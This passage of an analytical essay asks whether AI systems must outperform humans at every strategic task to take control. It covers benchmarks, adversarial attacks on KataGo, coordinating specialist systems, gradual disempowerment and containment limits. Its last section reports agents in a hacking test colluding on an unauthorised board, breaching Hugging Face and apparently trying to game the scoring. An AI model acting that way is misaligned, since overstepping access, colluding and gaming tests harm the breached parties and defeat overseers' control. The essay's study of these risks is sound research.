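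Using a model fitted to American data, Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of the productivity growth in the private business sector between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950. Better machines for the same tasks would have contributed little, because the tasks still done by hand would have held back the rest. In their forecasts, if AI continues past patterns, economic growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead behaved like the computer industry, growth would become explosive around 2060, but only once machines had taken over the last tasks holding back the rest.

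These figures are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks businesses had automated in which year, a measurement they call "heroic". In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' modest forecasts and AI companies' dramatic ones to disagreement about weak links.

Some people accept weak links but doubt that human labour will be among them for long. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that fairly ordinary hardware engineering is the main thing holding back robots, and that after 2030 the limits on growth will mostly be things like energy. Humans might still care for people with dementia, but expanding an industrial empire doesn't require that work. If this is right, weak links would still slow the economy but wouldn't give people any advantage over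 machines, since an energy shortage affects both.

The formula may not fit a struggle for power as well. It suits jobs that need every part to work, such as keeping factories and power stations running. Attacking such a system is easier, because breaking one link may be enough. Jones (2026) himself argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the risks forward, since someone could use an AI that was superhuman only at software to attack the financial system.

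### Do AI capabilities rise and fall together?

Whether AI performance on the weakest task catches up may depend on whether AI capabilities share a common cause. Researchers look for one with factor analysis, a statistical method that estimates how few hidden quantities, called factors, could explain the pattern in many systems' scores on many tests. If models that do well on one test do well on all the others, one factor may be enough.

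Early studies disagreed about how many factors underlie the abilities of language models. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found one general factor. The blog suggests that the studies conflicted partly because their tests didn't cover all the relevant abilities. A factor can't show up if none of the tests depend on it. Psychologists needed decades to develop a broad enough set of tests for people, and AI may need a different set.

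More recent work mostly finds one large factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares 17 tests by their rank correlations, which are 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median is 0.73 overall, 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. Because of this agreement, Epoch combines test results into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

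If scores are normally distributed, two tests with a correlation of 0.73 still rank nearly one pair of models in four in opposite orders. The correlations may also overstate how closely abilities are related in current models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that correlations tend to be higher when the tested models were released over a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost everything. A 2026 model beats a 2023 model at both coding and geography, which makes the two skills look closely related even if coding scores barely predict geography scores among models released in the same month.

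Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds a second factor besides general capability, but it is much smaller and only just stands out from random noise. Models that score high on it are good at working as agents but bad at vision and possibly at maths. The factor is called "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models.

A larger omission is that factor analysis doesn't compare models with people. It relies on differences between models, so a task they all fail contributes nothing to it, even if any child could do the task. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries to put people and AI models on one scale, but some tests are trivial for humans and hard for models, so no single level of difficulty fits both. It therefore extends the index to four axes.

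A study of AI in the workplace gives some idea of what models have in common. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) profiled six AI systems on 18 capabilities, including self-control, spatial understanding, social skill and different kinds of memory. A language model first rated, from 0 to 5, how much of each capability every test question demanded. Prunty and colleagues then estimated how high a demand each system could meet for each capability.

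The systems' scores varied more between capabilities than between model families. This suggests that the systems share many of the same strengths and weaknesses and differ mainly in overall level. But a 4 for working memory isn't comparable to a 4 for understanding other people, so some of the apparent strengths and weaknesses may come from how the researchers wrote the scales. The comparison also covered only six systems.

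If the finding holds up, it explains how one number can work well for ranking AI models but badly for comparing them with people. Weaknesses that models share hardly affect which model ranks higher, but humans could be ahead in exactly those areas.

### The correlation dilemma

These correlations seem to weaken the claim that risk arguments need only dominance. If AI capabilities are strongly correlated, a single number describes them nearly as well as a full profile, so there is little reason to avoid using one. If they are weakly correlated, a system is unlikely to dominate on a long list of tasks, as the earlier ten-task calculation showed, so the argument will rarely apply to a real system.

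The answer is that correlation between systems at one time is different from growth in every capability over time. Consider three AI systems and two tasks, with humans at 1 on both:

| | Hacking now | Planning now | Hacking after two years | Planning after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 0.25 | 32 | 1 |
| Q | 4 | 0.5 | 16 | 2 |
| R | 2 | 1 | 8 | 4 |

The better a system is at hacking, the worse it is at planning, so the rank correlation is −1 and no system dominates another. But both capabilities double every year, so after two years all three systems dominate humans, even though none of them dominates another.

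The reverse can happen too. Suppose three systems score 8, 16 and 24 in hacking and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in planning. Their capabilities are perfectly correlated, so a single number ranks them correctly in both. Yet none dominates humans, because all three are behind in planning.

A little algebra shows what a single number would leave out. Suppose one number g fixes all of a system's capabilities, so that its level on task i is aᵢ + bᵢg, with every bᵢ positive, and humans are at hᵢ. The system strictly dominates humans if and only if

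g > (hᵢ − aᵢ)/bᵢ for every task i.

All capabilities are perfectly correlated in this case, whatever the values of aᵢ and hᵢ, but those values determine how high g has to be for an AI system to dominate humans. Knowing g lets us rank AI systems. To know whether one of them dominates humans, we also need a list of tasks and the human level on each. A strong correlation makes the list easier to use, because dominance then begins at a definite value of g.

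Weak correlation is less of an obstacle than it seemed if AI improves on every task, because its average lead over humans then grows, and a large enough average lead can make up for having no correlation. Suppose its leads on ten tasks are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that it is ahead on all ten is about 18% if the average lead is 1, 79% if it is 2, and 99% if it is 3.

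This resolves the dilemma logically, but a defender of the danger premise still needs evidence that *every* strategic capability keeps growing relative to humans until it surpasses theirs.

The feature that inflates Epoch's correlations is some evidence of this. If models released years apart differ on almost any task, nearly everything people have tested has been improving. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, has measured this improvement more directly. A model's "50% time horizon" is the time a human professional needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that on software and research tasks the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024.

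METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that other domains show similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. This resembles the doubling example, where every capability grew at the same rate from a different starting point. A domain whose horizon is a thousand times shorter than software's is about ten doublings behind. It would reach software's present level in just under six years if its horizon doubles every seven months, or in a little over three years if it doubles every four.

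That isn't the date when AI would outperform people in the domain, however. According to METR, its horizons are closer to what a new employee or outside contractor could do than to what a professional who knows the job could. The estimates are also rough. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) gives a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, since overtaken by newer models, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

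Some abilities appear not to have improved. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, although GPT-5 may have made progress too small to earn a mark. The trends also come from tasks that researchers could score and time, and developers find those tasks the easiest to train models on. If Toner is right that AI improves more slowly at tasks such as holding a coalition together, extending the software trend to those tasks would predict dominance too early.

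## Is dominance enough for humans to lose control, and is it needed?

Suppose an AI system strictly dominates the best human groups on a sensible list of strategic tasks. It still can't do anything while it is switched off. The danger premise is that such a system *could* take control, and for that it needs more than skill:

- access to the networks, machines and people it would have to influence;
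- resources, such as money, computing power and energy;
- numbers, meaning enough copies or helpers to do all the work in time.

Whether it *would* take control also depends on whether its goals conflict with ours.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales follows Carlsmith in using "power" for roughly anything, such as money, that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals. Skill at hacking or persuasion is then one source of power among several, so one side can be ahead on every skill and still have less power overall.

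### Power instead of intelligence

Like Müller, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can rank minds on a single scale of intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and they don't propose comparing skills task by task. People today are biologically much the same as our distant ancestors, but we can alter the planet's climate because we have better knowledge and tools.

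Narayanan and Kapoor describe the fear of AI as an argument with two steps. Rising capability gives AI systems more power, and that power leads to humans losing control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to keep rising. They say people who worry about superintelligence have little hope of keeping more capable systems from gaining power, so those people try to give powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would limit the systems' power by giving each one access only to what its job requires, monitoring what it does, and installing automatic cut-offs. People don't need to be better than the system at planning or research to use these measures, just as a bank clerk can refuse a loan to someone who knows far more about finance.

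But some strategic tasks are ways of gaining access. Restrictions on an AI system usually consist of software or people following rules, and a system that dominates us is better than we are at breaking into software and persuading people. In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so a system can't remove them just by improving its own design. That is a good answer to someone who expects a machine to gain power by rewriting its own code, but it is less convincing if the machine can also hack, bargain and hire people, because it can use those abilities to change things outside itself.

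Cutting off a system's connections altogether would be safer but would make the system much less useful. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a constant temptation to let AI do larger jobs from start to finish. They think the risks will discourage companies from giving up too much control, since unreliable AI is bad for business. But they leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. That is a large omission in an argument about power, because armies have reasons other than profit to give machines authority.

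Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will achieve dominance. They predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that there is no reason to think evolution made humans as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they were not talking about unaided brains, and that better tools and data improve human forecasting. They don't think an enormous amount of computation gives a machine the same advantage in forecasting as in chess.

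The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are some evidence against this prediction, since AI was more persuasive than even elite debaters. But no participant gave up more than a £1 bonus, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests of this kind because people often give to charity voluntarily.

Another critic, in *AI is not normal technology*, accepts their points about unreliable systems and slow adoption but thinks AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Even if it does, people might still control AI.

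### How much power does ability bring?

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) asks how much power a machine would gain by surpassing individual humans. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from what other people have discovered, built and organised. Similarly, the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. We shouldn't expect an AI that is somewhat better than one person to match what a whole society can do.

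This is a strong objection to any argument that compares AI with individual people. It is weaker when the danger premise is about the best human groups, because a system that outperformed the Manhattan Project would have to do the work of a hundred thousand people. Grace also thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating.

Her point about starting resources is harder to answer. Money, allies, social standing and trust also help an agent gain power, and she knows of no reason why an advantage in intelligence must eventually outweigh a disadvantage in everything else. She notes that elephants don't rule gnats, and that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. The IQ figures are weak evidence about dominance, because a high IQ doesn't make someone better than everyone else at business,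 persuasion and hacking. But even a system with all those advantages would at first be limited by the resources it started with.

Suppose AI systems begin with one ten-thousandth of the world's wealth, and human wealth grows by 3% a year. If the systems' wealth grows by 10% a year, they will take about 140 years to own half of all wealth. If it grows by 50% a year, they will take about 25 years. AI is better than humans at making money in both cases, so we can't tell from dominance alone which to expect.

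The calculation assumes that AI systems keep their earnings. Grace thinks it quite plausible that they won't receive wages, because they would work without them, and that the money will go to their human owners. Defenders of the risk argument reply that people could legally own the economy and still find it harder and harder to get what they want from it. An owner who can't follow what a company's AI systems are doing may have to accept whatever the systems recommend.

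Grace also asks how much "headroom" there is above human performance. Nobody can beat a good player at noughts and crosses, and the weather may be too chaotic for even the best forecaster to predict much further ahead. If a strategic task has no headroom, AI can at best tie with the best humans at it, which rules out *strict* dominance. The danger premise should therefore allow ties on tasks where humans already do as well as anything could. Grace expects plenty of headroom in competitive tasks, which include most of the tasks that matter in a struggle for power.

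The outcome also depends on how much labour AI systems supply and what they use it for. Suppose AI does half of the world's mental work, one-tenth of that half comes from systems with goals of their own, and those systems spend 1% of their effort on gaining power. Only 0.05% of the world's mental work then goes into an AI power grab. Grace is right that this could be too little to succeed quickly. But if the human half is the work of four billion people, 0.05% of the total is equivalent to the work of a conspiracy of four million people.

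Finally, Grace points out that much the same argument applies to corporations, which pursue goals that don't quite match ours and can do things no individual can. A large technology company probably outperforms any one of its customers at every strategic task, yet its customers haven't lost control of the world to it. One reply is that companies consist of people, who can refuse orders or leave, and are hard to coordinate in large numbers. Grace accepts that such differences may exist, but says the argument about AI then has to mention them. The example also shows that dominating individuals isn't enough for control when governments and rival companies can resist.

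How capable an AI system must be to take over depends on what everyone else has. Defenders of the risk argument sometimes say that developers will keep improving AI until a system can take over, whatever advantages humans have today, but improvement alone may not be enough. One soldier with a machine gun could defeat a large group of Roman swordsmen, but it doesn't follow that better weapons will eventually let one soldier conquer the world, because other soldiers have machine guns too. Whether AI is similar depends largely on whether other AI systems would help us. If they are copies of the same model, they may be more inclined to cooperate with one another.

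### Can we trade with something better at everything?

Even if AI systems outperformed us at everything, there might still be work for us because of *comparative advantage*, a principle that economists use to explain why countries trade. Comparative advantage depends on what each side must give up to do a task, as well as on how well each side does it.

| | Designs per hour | Repairs per hour |
|---|---|---|
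| AI | 12 | 6 |
| Human | 1 | 2 |

The AI is better at both tasks, but one repair takes it as long as two designs, while a repair takes a human only half as long as a design. Suppose they trade one design for one repair. A human who spends an hour on repairs gets two designs in exchange, instead of the one she could have made herself. The AI gives up two designs and gets two repairs, which would have taken it as long as four designs. Both sides gain, even though the AI dominates.

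They gain because the AI's lead is uneven, twelvefold in design but only threefold in repairs. If the AI could do 24 repairs an hour, its lead would be twelvefold in both, and neither side would gain from this kind of trade.

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a livable income. The AI could do the human's two repairs in 20 minutes, so nobody with access to the AI would pay her more than the price of 20 minutes of its time. If the AI costs $30 an hour, she can earn at most $10 an hour, and if its price falls to 30 cents, she can earn at most 10 cents. Her income might hold up if a shortage of chips or electricity kept AI expensive. She could also stop trading and make what she needs herself, but only if she still had the land, tools and energy. After lorries arrived, horses could still pull carts, but for most owners the work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

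The principle also doesn't determine who has political control. Humans could gain from trade without owning the factories, making the laws or commanding the army. Trade also requires each side to respect the other's property, and a system that could take what it wanted might have no reason to pay for it. In our example, the AI gains two designs from each hour of human work. If keeping the human alive uses resources worth more than that, the AI would do better without her.

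### Better on average but still beatable

A score usually summarises how well a system does against many opponents or on many problems. An opponent looking for a way to win needs only one weakness. If w(A, q) is the chance that system A beats strategy q, then its average result against N strategies is

(w(A, q₁) + … + w(A, q_N))/N,

but its result against an opponent who has found the best strategy is the smallest w(A, q). A system that always beats 999 strategies and always loses to one has an average of 99.9% and a worst case of zero.

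Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found such a weakness in KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they trained an attacking program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but had no access to the network's internal workings. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

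The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. It won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowered that estimate only one move before losing the ring.

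The attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, but even amateurs can beat the attacker. These results form a circle, so even within the single task of playing Go, one score per player could not predict them all. The same may be true of other contests, including hacking and military strategy.

People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it by studying the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program. He won even after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat any opponent.

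KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a Go program with a different kind of neural network. All three defences remained vulnerable to attackers given new training, and the new network also lost to attacks using rings.

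| KataGo version | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023, trained on examples | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, trained on more examples | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The defences stopped nearly all the attacks KataGo had trained against and made new ones harder to find. But a separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the nine-round version, beat that version in 81% of games when it searched 512 positions per move. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make attacks require too much computing power to be practical, but by 2024 nobody had shown this for KataGo.

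These results give people some hope of defeating a system that outperforms them on average, but they would have to find its weakness in time. The Go researchers could play as many games as they liked against an opponent that never changed. An AI company could test its own system in a similar way, but the results would help in a real conflict only if the system behaved as it had in the tests. An AI system could also search for weaknesses in people, who are harder to retrain.

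Someone defending the danger premise can avoid the problem by requiring the AI to be ahead even against the best strategy humans could find. That standard is much closer to what it would take to win, but average scores can't show that a system meets it. A system that did meet it would still need access, resources, numbers and a reason to act against us, so dominance alone doesn't prove that a catastrophe will follow.

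### Specialists working together

Humans could also lose control to AI systems that don't dominate them. Consider three specialists:

| | Hacking | Persuasion | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Specialist X | 90 | 20 | 20 |
| Specialist Y | 20 | 90 | 20 |
| Specialist Z | 20 | 20 | 90 |
| X, Y and Z together | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Each specialist scores below humans on two of the three tasks and averages 43, against 50 for humans. But if each task goes to the best specialist for it, the group scores 90 on all three and strictly dominates humans. An evaluator who tested the systems one at a time would miss this.

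The group doesn't have to cooperate very well. If handing work from one system to another reduced its quality by a third, the group would still score 60 on every task. It would lose its lead only if handovers reduced quality by more than four-ninths. Pooling helps less with work that needs two skills at once, such as a conversation that requires both persuasion and technical knowledge.

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, Weinstein-Raun's post on strategically superhuman agents, concludes that anyone trying to contain AI has to identify and limit every *set* of abilities that would be enough for a system to escape. Ten abilities form 1,023 sets. If one set is enough, any larger set that contains it is enough too, so they would only need to find the smallest dangerous sets, but they can't do that by checking each ability separately.

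People who use AI can raise their scores in the same way. If humans can use X for hacking, they score 90, 50 and 50. If they can use all three specialists, they score 90 on everything, and the AI group no longer dominates them. People who can use every AI system without any loss of performance never score lower than those systems on any task, because they can either do the task themselves or hand it to the best machine. Narayanan and Kapoor have something close to this in mind when they say that humans can absorb other intelligences into their own, and that no useful sense of "intelligence" makes AI more intelligent than people using AI.

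That result depends on people losing nothing when they use the tools. Suppose they get only 90% of a tool's performance because they have to explain what they want and check the answer. They then score 81 on each task, and an AI group whose members work together perfectly is ahead again at 90. Grace expects such losses to matter mainly in short, fast tasks. For example, getting out a calculator is a nuisance in a supermarket but not when buying a house. So people with good tools might keep up with AI in science but fall behind in a conflict that changed by the minute.

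People would also have to do without these tools if X, Y and Z were working together against them.

### Losing influence without a fight

The scenarios so far involve an opponent, whether one system or a group. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how people could lose control without one. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people to take part. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want.

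Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work. A general strike would threaten most of its income, so it has to pay attention to workers. If AI companies later provide 95% of the revenue, a general strike threatens at most 5%. Citizens may still have the vote, but they have lost one of the main things that backed it up. The AI companies also have more money to lobby for laws that suit them, which could make the change harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such effects could reinforce one another until humans permanently lost their influence, without any AI system planning it.

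Gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI to do better work than people. A company might replace a lawyer who scores 50 with a system that scores 45 if the system costs a hundredth as much. The system would count as ahead only if we compared what each could do on the same budget. So AI has to be competitive across much of the economy, but no single system has to be better than the best human groups at seizing power.

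One objection is that people would notice they were losing control and stop it. Voters could tax AI companies and share out the money, or require humans to make certain decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect more and more human jobs to consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it does it. That would preserve human control if the people doing the checking could say no. But a supervisor who has to approve a thousand decisions an hour, in a company that will fail if it works more slowly than its rivals, has little influence over them. Better knowledge of AI's strengths and weaknesses wouldn't tell us whether societies would act in time, because that depends on politics.

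If the owners of AI companies kept control of their systems, most people could lose their power to other people without humanity as a whole losing control to AI. Bales notes that whether every form of human disempowerment would be bad is a further question.

### Harm from a single ability

A catastrophe doesn't always require taking control. A system that was excellent at designing dangerous viruses and poor at everything else couldn't take control, but it might help someone kill a very large number of people. Weinstein-Raun says AI agents won't pose existential risks before they reach human level at strategic action. That may be true of agents acting on their own, but it doesn't cover a person who supplies the strategy and uses AI for the one skill he lacks.

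In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan respond to a critic who raises cyberattacks and biological weapons. The critic thinks AI could quickly become dangerous in many new areas, and that this justifies restricting what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather make society more resilient to attacks, but they acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in this. Resilience can limit the harm from a single AI ability only if someone pays for it before an attack.

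An attacker doesn't even have to be better than the defenders at the one task that matters, because it can try more than once. Suppose defenders stop 98% of attacks. If there are 100 attacks and each has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

Copies of one model probably make similar mistakes, so their attempts aren't fully independent and the true figure could be lower. But AI makes it easy to try many times, and in hacking one success can be enough.

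In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test was scored. So the agents didn't need to want power to cause a serious breach. They had a narrow goal that conflicted with what people wanted, and enough skill, access and numbers to pursue it.

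Nobody had shown that these agents were better than humans at every strategic task, or even better than the best human teams at hacking. People also stayed in control. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, and it then moved to contain them. By 20 July the attack had been over for a week, a long time for OpenAI not to know what hundreds of its agents had done.

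There may be other incidents the public hasn't heard about. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that regulators should interpret the European Union's reporting rules according to their purpose, so that incidents like this one don't go unreported. It also mentions two incidents from May and June 2026 that came to light only later, one involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and the other an Australian government health portal.

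The breach shows why failing the dominance test isn't evidence that a system is safe. If OpenAI had known in June that its agents were worse than people at long-range planning, that wouldn't have been a reason to expect them to stay out of Hugging Face. But the breach is much smaller than a loss of human control, so it can't show that AI systems without dominance could take over.
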